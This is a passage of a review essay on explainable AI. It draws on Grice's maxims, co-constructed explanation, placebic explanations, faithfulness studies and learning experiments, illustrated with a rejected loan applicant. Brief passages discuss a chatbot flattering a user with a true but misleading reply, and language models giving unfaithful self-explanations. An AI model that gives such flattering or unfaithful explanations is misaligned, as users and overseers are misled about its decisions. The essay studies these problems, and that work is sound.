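| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "People with your debts usually default." (The officer has never checked.) | "Your debt took 15 points off your score." |
| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | "You did not meet our criteria." | "You scored 25 and needed 30." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "The average applicant earns 50." | "With a debt of 20, you would have got the loan." |
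| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Income −10, debt −5." | "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 10 points for income and 5 for debt." |

"With a debt of 20, you would have got the loan" is almost enough to answer her question, so an officer who listed all four repairs would break the maxim of quantity again.

The maxims can also conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. A speaker may have to choose between telling the listener too little and claiming something without enough evidence. If the applicant asks whether she will get the loan next year, the officer could answer "yes, if you owe 20 by then." That is informative, but the officer can't know whether the bank will still use the same formula. Answering "yes, under the current formula" satisfies both maxims.

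People seem to follow these rules without instruction. Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this in *Attribution in Conversational Context*. According to Miller, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed the listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite an unusual factor that they thought the listener didn't know. Surprisingly, people who generally adjust their behaviour to the social situation were no more likely than others to adjust their explanations.

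### Implicature and dilution

Listeners expect speakers to cooperate, so they infer things the speaker hasn't said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on petrol, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver can infer that the station is open, since the reply would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this kind of unstated suggestion an implicature.

A bank can mislead people through implicature even if everything it says is true. "We cannot offer you a loan at present" suggests that waiting will help, although time is not a factor in the formula. Small changes in wording can also change what listeners infer. Bertram Malle and colleagues compared "she went back because the key is in the house" with "she went back because she thinks the key is in the house". Listeners assume from the first that the speaker shares her belief, while the second leaves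 this open. Similarly, "we rejected you because you are a poor risk" commits the bank to a claim about the applicant, while "because our program rated you a poor risk" describes only what the program did.

How much people absorb from an explanation depends on who they think is giving it. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident, either from a neutral bystander or from a driver involved in it. Participants later remembered incorrect assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, but not those in the driver's. Miller expects people who distrust an AI system to treat its explanations as biased. The opposite mistake seems just as likely, because people who think of software as neutral may accept whatever its wording suggests.

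Because people expect what they are told to be relevant, extra facts can also weaken a good reason. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme, with higher grades if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the researchers had picked the facts at random. People had apparently given weight to the irrelevant facts because they assumed that somebody had a reason for mentioning them.

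If the bank tells the applicant that her debt took 15 points off her score, and adds that she has been a customer for six years and applied online, she may conclude that her debt mattered less than it did. A bank takes this risk when it follows its main reasons with a list of every feature the program used. The follow-up study suggests that labeling the list as complete could keep applicants from taking an item's presence as a sign of its importance, but no one has tested such a label.

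### Building an explanation together

Hilton's model gives the listener little to do beyond asking the question. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, object that research on explainable AI generally treats the listener as a passive receiver, and they aim part of this objection at Miller's phrase "knowledge transfer". They accept that transfer is a key element of explaining, but it is only the third of five jobs, which they take from research in linguistics:

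1. The two people establish that the topic is relevant.
2. They settle what needs explaining.
3. The explainer sets out the procedures, concepts or causes.
4. They close the explanation.
5. They move on to other talk.

The second job matters most for the objection. Rohlfing and colleagues think that people often discover the gap in the listener's knowledge by talking, and that the gap changes as they talk, whereas designers usually assume it is fixed before the conversation starts. Suppose our applicant asks why the bank rejected her and hears that a debt of 30 took 15 points off her score. She realises that the bank's records are out of date, because she has already paid off half the debt. With a debt of 15, she would have scored 32.5 and got the loan. She now needs to discuss the records rather than the formula she first asked about.

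Rohlfing and colleagues call their alternative co-construction, because the explainer and the listener build the understanding together. It relies on monitoring (watching for signs of what the other person has understood) and scaffolding (temporary help pitched just above what someone can do alone). In their notation, *C* is the listener's current understanding, which the explainer can't observe directly. *M*(*C*) is the explainer's estimate of it, based on the listener's questions, mistakes and gestures, and *G* is the understanding the explainer is aiming for. The explainer keeps comparing *M*(*C*) with *G* and acts on the difference. All three can change during the conversation, so a formal model of the listener supplies only the first estimate.

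Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych as evidence that monitoring matters. Pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, but all the pairs were working on a joint task, not explaining anything. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about which kinds of scaffolding help in explanatory conversations. Their framework is a research programme, and they did not test a system built on it.

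Their objection is a good argument against delivering a finished explanation and stopping there, but not against judging an explanation by what the listener gains, since two people can build an explanation together and both end up with the same mistaken belief.

Some older systems monitored their users. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from the early 1990s, asked questions such as "Do you know X?" and treated a request for clarification as a sign of missing knowledge. It planned its explanation step by step and started a smaller dialogue whenever the user interrupted. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a system that recorded the effect each statement should have on the user's beliefs, so it could recover when a statement didn't have that effect. According to Miller, Cawsey evaluated EDGE only informally, with a few people. He suspects this kind of interaction fell out of favour because researchers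 turned from rule-based systems to neural networks and concentrated on simplifying them.

Sometimes a repair requires evidence rather than another explanation. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar illustrate this with the sentence "the water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation if the listener already knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot if the listener doubts it. When our applicant denies owing 30, telling her again how debt lowers a score won't help. The bank has to show her its evidence or correct its records.

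The explainer also has to know when to stop. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposes ending with an examination, in which the explainer asks new questions that the listener can answer only by applying what she has learned. This tests her understanding better than a nod, which shows only that she thinks she has understood. Walton adds a rule for stopping on practical grounds, since a listener could otherwise keep asking for explanations forever.

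### When people read too much into an explanation

A listener who misreads an explanation may feel no need to ask anything. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a customer called Alex, who had asked for a higher credit-card limit. A neural network had given his application a score of 31. Participants studied three explanations of the score, one at a time:

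- **Feature importance:** SHAP scores for the network's six features.
- **Counterfactual:** the smallest set of changes that would produce a better result.
- **ICE curves** (individual conditional expectation): for each feature, a curve that shows how Alex's score would change if only that feature changed.

After each explanation, the researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a particular feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to score 50. None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Participants generally understood what an explanation did show, but they rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer. They made assumptions about how the explanation worked and based their answers on those. All nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the ICE curves, and seven assumed that the features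 in the counterfactual were the most important ones.

Four people also thought that a SHAP score showed whether to raise or lower a feature. One of them reasoned that features with negative scores must be too low, so Alex should increase them. By that logic, our applicant would see "income −10, debt −5" and decide to take on more debt.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people need to know the details an explanation hides in order to interpret it correctly. The interview may have exaggerated the problem. Participants had to answer each question using only the explanation they were given, and people who follow Grice's maxims will assume that a question they are asked has an answer.

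Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tended to choose a favourite, use it for everything, and either treat the other two as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant who had read the feature scores still preferred to judge importance from the ICE curves.

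Research on learning has found that correct information often fails to replace a misconception unless someone points out the conflict, explains why the old idea is wrong, and supplies a better one. The researchers' system, Explanation Navigator, follows this pattern. A language model works out what the user wants to know and checks it against a written description of what the current explanation can support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the user learns why and receives one that can. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, so the language model doesn't have to produce the numbers.

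In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it, a second also used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Explanation Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with the explanation in view but no chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

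| What people had used beforehand | SHAP scores | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The first row shows that the problem was not just an effect of the interviews, because people made the same mistake when "cannot tell" was one of the options. The improvement could have had a trivial cause, since anyone who always chose "cannot tell" would get all six questions right. But people who had used the Navigator also did about 13 percentage points better on the other four questions than people who had seen only the explanation. They had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. (The overall scores given for SHAP, 49.3% with the explanation only and 76.0% with the Navigator, don't fit these results, which imply about 44% and 72%.)

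This is knowledge transfer, since people applied what they had learned to new cases without the chatbot. But much of what they learned was about explanations. Someone who correctly answers "cannot tell" has learned the limits of a chart but may still not know how the network would treat the applicant.

The experiment also doesn't show whether pointing out the limits was necessary, because no group used the ordinary chatbot that simply supplied a suitable explanation. The evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. The two chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, which may account for part of their advantage over that group.

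### Language models as teachers

In all these systems, a separate program or person explains the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should instead teach people about itself. In agentic interpretability, as they define it, the model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it, does so over several turns of conversation, and builds up a picture of what that person knows, which helps the person build a better picture of the model.

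Researchers had already taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human. In one example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, introduce a new concept, and set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. It would then quiz the player to find the remaining gaps.

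Kim and colleagues measure success by simulatability. If a model tells someone that it prefers flowery answers, for instance, that person should be able to predict how it will rate new answers. The test matters because a model's account of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues write that models have little insight into why they perform well or badly.

They acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and that it depends on the model's cooperation, so they recommend examining a model's internal workings when deception would be dangerous. They also note that tests are expensive, and hard to repeat because each person's replies change what the model does next. They suggest using simulated users during development, although real people must eventually take the tests. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

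A model that teaches in this way has to judge what its user knows and wants. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind", and researchers usually test it in language models with short stories and multiple-choice questions. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether techniques that raise scores on such tests also improve conversations. They tried two kinds of instructions and two kinds of extra training on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models.

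No technique significantly improved simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. Simulated counselling improved, but only slightly. GPT-4o's average score on one set of conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58 at best. Extra training also lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct by up to 0.40 points. When 100 people talked to versions of the models about personal problems, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and ranked the replies, they showed no significant preference for the modified models.

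None of these conversations involved explaining a model, so the results are only indirect evidence about agentic interpretability. But they suggest that developers can't assume a model that scores better on theory-of-mind tests will teach better.

### The costs of conversation

Many people may not want to make the effort that conversation takes. The Explanation Navigator experiment required everyone who had a chatbot to ask at least ten questions, and they asked about 12 on average, so the results don't show how many they would have asked by choice. A language model classified 77.5% of the questions as going beyond what the displayed explanation could show. This suggests a need for follow-up answers, though people who must ask five questions about each chart will soon run out of ones that the chart can answer. Experienced users may need less of this help. Miller warns that explaining every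 decision can distract people once they have learned how a system behaves.

A fluent partner may also tell people what pleases them. Monitoring can make this worse, because a system that adjusts its explanation until the listener seems satisfied may satisfy her by agreeing with her. Kim and colleagues note that a language model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. Suppose our applicant asks a chatbot whether paying off 5 of her debt would get her the loan, and it replies that this would certainly improve her score. The reply is true, since her score would rise to 27.5, and it may well please her. But its implicature, that she would get the loan, is false, because the bank's program would still reject her.

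Neither the Explanation Navigator experiment nor Gong and colleagues' study measured how often such replies occur. Asking the applicant to predict the program's decision for a debt of 25 would reveal the mistake, but asking whether she was satisfied would not.

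## Truth: whether a satisfying explanation describes the model

A chatbot that pleases an applicant by misleading her is one example of a wider risk. Social science describes the explanations that people ask for, accept and find natural. A designer can build a method around these preferences and test it by asking people whether they like the results, without ever comparing an explanation with the model. The method may therefore be very effective at conveying false beliefs.

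### Faithful, plausible and satisfying

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually did, and plausible if it seems coherent and convincing to the reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these as separate qualities and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making better decisions. Satisfaction is whether people say they liked an explanation. It is the easiest of the four to measure because it takes only a questionnaire.

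The applicant was refused the loan because she lost 6 points for applying on paper. "You applied on paper" is a faithful explanation, but it sounds like a mistake or an excuse. "You have not been in your job long enough" sounds sensible, but it is unfaithful because the program has no information about jobs. Martens and colleagues give almost the same example of unfaithfulness, an explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model never used it. If the applicant believes the explanation about her job, she may stay in it for another year, apply on paper again, and fail again. If she is told about the paper form, she could reapply online the same day.

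The bank may prefer the plausible version out of self-interest. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision, for example by attributing the decision to an acceptable feature that stands in for a legally protected one.

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. Even an honest developer whose model is accurate for odd reasons may therefore be tempted to show more plausible ones.

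### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information. The term comes from an experiment at a copying machine at the City University of New York. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how an experimenter approached 120 adults just before they paid for their copies and asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

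| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree to small requests out of habit if they hear anything that sounds like a reason, but consider the reason itself when agreeing takes effort.

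Popular accounts often leave out the condition that the favour be small, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) complains in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. He also shows that the data are weak. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the difference between 60% and 93% is five people. When he combines small and large favours, the empty reason falls halfway between no reason and the real one, with 37.5% agreeing without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real reason.

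*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication, failed to reproduce the result. In one of her studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Her wording differed from the original study's, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If they are right, a rejected loan applicant should be among the people most likely to notice an empty explanation, because the applicant has far more at stake than a place in a queue.

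Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with either no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. They report similar levels of trust for placebic and real explanations. But the study measured trust rather than learning, and with so few people in three groups, it could easily have missed a difference.

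In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured both learning and satisfaction in a larger experiment. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends largely on how long they live. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

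Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age to file after each one. A third received no explanations. Another third received placebic ones, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as that this person will live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations. The table shows how far their answers were from the best age, on average.

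| Explanations during practice | Error in practice (years) | Error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had received placebic ones (*p* = 0.0025), which had no measurable effect on learning. Their advantage over people who had received no explanations was less certain. They earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in errors, measured in years, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.073).

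Despite this difference in learning, the two groups that received explanations were within half a point of each other in their satisfaction with the AI agent, on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction also had no detectable relation to how well a person did on the test.

This result depends partly on the questions asked. Two of the three statements in the satisfaction measure were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. Three other statements asked whether the explanations had helped. Ratings on these were higher for the actionable explanations, though not significantly (*p* = 0.09), and people who gave higher ratings did better in the test (a correlation of −0.32 with error). But participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so those who had done well may have credited the explanations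 for their success.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles. Actionable explanations led to higher scores than placebic ones but were not significantly more satisfying. Neither study found that people were significantly more satisfied with placebic explanations than with no explanation. The two experiments therefore show that people's satisfaction did not distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, but not that people are happy with any explanation.

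The placebic explanations about Social Security were also true, since filing at 70 was the best choice for that person. A false explanation might be easier to notice, because it can conflict with something the reader knows. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues studied "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful, in a task about whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People tended to trust their own intuitions, and the bogus explanations did not simply make them follow the AI.

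### Explanations that are partly wrong

Most explanations of complex models are only partly faithful. Developers compare explanation methods by scoring their correctness, another name for faithfulness, and assume that people will understand a model better if the score is higher. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by varying correctness in steps.

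Each of their 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or B. Each line had 200 points and was random except for a 30-point stretch, where the researchers had added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not tell by eye which peak or valley had been added. They had to rely on a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where the AI had supposedly found its evidence, but it did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

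The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know exactly what a correct explanation was. One group saw heatmaps in the correct place. For the other three, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways so that they overlapped the correct stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

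| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations taught people more, but not in proportion. People with 70% correct heatmaps learned very little, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing, although most of the highlighted area was still right. Lowering correctness further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

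Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, only 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many others performed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern, and nine described a wrong one. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly.

People's ratings of their own understanding only weakly reflected this. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although people in these two groups could barely predict the AI. Ratings were related to how accurately people predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and mainly among those who already predicted well. A developer would therefore learn less from such ratings when the explanations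 contained errors.

The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test, so people may have learned to read the AI's answer from its explanation without learning much about the AI. No group worked without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, in a task where people had no knowledge of their own to rely on. A loan officer, by contrast, might notice that a program has no data on employment stability.

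Studies of real explanation methods have found a less clear relationship. Baer and colleagues describe work by Colin and others in which people used heatmaps to learn to predict image classifiers' outputs. Methods with higher correctness scores did not clearly help people more, and on some datasets higher scores were associated with worse predictions. The heatmaps also differed in complexity and appearance, which may have mattered more than modest differences in correctness.

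### When a language model explains itself

Language models can give fluent reasons for their own answers, so plausibility is rarely the problem. Whether the reasons are faithful is hard to check, because nobody can simply look up a model's real ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the difficulty by testing simulatability. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), works as follows:

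1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two characteristics.
3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer about the new patient. It guesses once knowing only the first model's original answer, and once after also reading the explanation.
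4. The first model answers the question about the new patient, which shows whether each guess was right.

Over many pairs of questions, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The measure is then

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. Perfect prediction gives 100%, useless explanations give 0%, and misleading ones give a negative number.

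Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. They used 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For each of the ten models that the paper reports in detail, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

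An explanation might help a predictor even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which the researchers see as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of why any model might give that answer.

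The observers in this study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also ran a similar test with people. The 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

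The volunteers' gain is about 5% on the formula used by Mayne and colleagues. The language models that Hong and Roth tested as judges improved far more, a stronger judge by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one by about 30. The judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so a large gain for a language model is poor evidence that people will gain too.

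The volunteers' written comments suggest why the explanations helped them so little. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to it. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

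The two studies also used different questions. Hong and Roth's were about general knowledge, so predicting an answer often required knowing what GPT-4 had learned about other facts. Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. In their example, a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. That explanation may be perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues' questions might produce a larger gain with human observers than Hong and Roth found, but nobody has tried this.

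### Checking explanations against evidence

Readers depend less on an explanation if they can check it. In *Show me the evidence*, also a chapter of Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checking system. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and an explanation, and they could open the two documents the AI had used. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and reported what they had based their decision on.

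One group received explanations that justified the verdict, and another received explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain. The third group's explanations only repeated the verdict and the percentage, which makes them close to placebic. People still rated these 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness on average, compared with 5.12 and 4.98 for the other two kinds.

Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The second figure includes the group whose explanations were empty, which exaggerates the gap. The difference was significant among people given real explanations of the verdict (71.0% versus 61.4%), but not among those given explanations of the AI's certainty (64.8% versus 59.5%).

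The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. Overall, they accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. People with real explanations opened fewer documents, but some used the explanations and documents together. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

In earlier studies, few people followed links to an AI's sources, but in this study 64% opened both documents for every claim. The documents were one click away on the same screen, and the researchers had redesigned the task to make people assess the AI. People may also judge evidence by how plausible it seems. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible.

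A document about a claim helps people decide whether the AI's verdict is right, but doesn't show how the AI reached it. Trying altered applications on the bank's program would show that the rejected applicant's time in her job played no part in the decision, which no document would show.

### Simplifications that teach

A complete description of a network with millions of internal values would be faithful but useless to almost everyone. An explanation that people can follow must leave things out and may have to describe the model as simpler than it is. Mittelstadt and colleagues defend such simplifications as teaching tools, citing the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. They add the condition that the listener know where the simplification is accurate, where it fails, and where its behaviour is uncertain.

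Suppose another bank's program rejects everyone who owes more than 40, and otherwise approves applicants whose income minus half of debt is at least 30. The rule "Income minus half of debt, and you need 30" is a false description of this program, but it gives the right answer for everyone who owes 40 or less. A loan officer who knows this limit can use the short rule safely, but one who doesn't will wrongly expect the program to approve an applicant who earns 60 and owes 50, because 60 minus half of 50 is 35.

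Feature scores simplify less obviously, by giving a single weight to a feature whose effect may vary. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this by adapting Miller's insect example. Someone who believes that a six-legged creature with four wings is a bee will probably still believe it if told that the creature has three wings, since it may have lost one. If told that it has two, they may decide that it is a fly, so no single weight for "wings" can describe both reactions.

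Hidden comparisons affect explanations of image classifications as well as loan decisions. Some methods measure the importance of part of an image by replacing it and observing how the prediction changes. If the replacement is plain grey, parts that were already grey will seem to have no effect. If the method blurs the image instead, the classifier will seem to ignore colour. Each result is correct for the comparison used, but misleads a reader who doesn't know what that comparison was.

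Readers also need to know about omissions, such as the lymph nodes missing from the breast-cancer explanation.

Some evidence suggests that stating the limits helps. People who had used the Explanation Navigator, which pointed out what a chart could not show, were much less likely to read false answers into new charts. But that experiment did not test charts that were themselves wrong. Baer and colleagues did not test whether a warning about the misplaced heatmaps would have helped. A warning might have made people more cautious, but it would not have shown them where to look instead.

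An applicant can easily apply the limit "this rule holds if you owe 40 or less", because she knows her own debt. But she cannot tell from a LIME explanation whether an income of 45 is close enough to hers for the explanation to apply. For people in her position, Mittelstadt and colleagues favour exact statements about a single alternative case, such as a debt that would have got her the loan.

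## Lasting knowledge: what people can do after the AI is gone

An applicant who reads in a letter that a debt of 20 would have got her the loan can use that statement today. By next year she may have lost the letter, changed jobs and applied to another bank. Knowledge is lasting if she can still use it without the AI, after a delay, and on tasks that differ from the one she learned it on. Researchers have tested the first condition much more often than the other two. For example, the predicted foils that Buçinca and colleagues used improved people's unaided choices, but the test came right after the training and used the same kind of task.

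### Reasons without a recommendation

Research on navigation aids suggests that people learn less when a device makes the decision for them. In an experiment by Dey and colleagues, everyone could see their position on a map, and some people also saw arrows showing when to turn. Both groups navigated equally well, but those without arrows learned significantly more. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) investigated whether AI advice has the same effect as the arrows.

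Participants looked at two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each person answered three different questions about each of eight facts. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

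In each of the researchers' three experiments, people answered some questions with no AI and then heard only whether they were right ("minimal feedback"). For other questions, they also read the relevant fact after answering ("explanation feedback"). For the rest, they had help from a simulated AI, which took a different form in each experiment.

The researchers measured improvement as a share of the largest possible gain, as Mayne and colleagues did for language models. A person who was right half the time at first and three quarters of the time later has a gain of 0.5. If someone's score fell, they divided the loss by the first score instead. The table shows the average gains.

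| Help from the AI | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, minimal feedback | Gain afterwards, explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, but only after people had given their own answer (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

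People who received a recommendation with an explanation chose better at the time, but they learned no more than from hearing "correct" or "not quite". Having people answer first did not help either. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier work the same design had made people less likely to follow an AI blindly. When the AI gave only the explanation, people learned about as much as from explanation feedback. The researchers repeated this third experiment with about 300 new people and got the same result.

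They suggest that people who already have an answer don't need to think about the reason for it. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. This is plausible, but no experiment directly compared explanations alone with explanations plus recommendations. The comparison relies on the two kinds of feedback, which were the same throughout. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone, but to the recommended meal otherwise, so the arrows may have drawn people's attention to the explanation.

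Explanation feedback worked well, which shows that an explanation can still teach people something when they read it after deciding. People who answered first and then saw the AI's advice read the same kind of fact but weren't told whether they had been right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may also study feedback more carefully than optional advice from a machine.

The simulated AI was always right, so the study doesn't show how well people learn from one that makes mistakes. The benefit also varied, with people who said they enjoy thinking hard gaining 0.39 from explanations alone and the others gaining 0.26. The study was short, with a median of six minutes for the paid participants, so it didn't test what people remembered the next day.

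A bank could use this design to train loan officers, by showing them how the program weighs income and debt and letting them work out the decision. The bank could not use it for our applicant, who needs to know whether she has the loan. The meal questions were also unusually easy to answer from the explanation, since one fact was enough to choose between two meals. An officer given a few feature scores from a complicated model might not be able to decide.

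### Help now or skill later

Explanations alone improved people's choices at the time and their knowledge afterwards, but designers may not always be able to achieve both. In the house-price experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the designs that best taught people the task were not the ones that best helped them weigh the AI's advice. People who were initially weak at predicting prices worked best with visible rules of moderate complexity, which gave them some of both benefits.

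A bank whose officers will always have the program should therefore measure how well they work with it. But a bank that wants its officers to cope when the program is unavailable, or to notice when it has gone wrong, has to measure what they can do alone, and the design that does best on one measure may not do best on the other.

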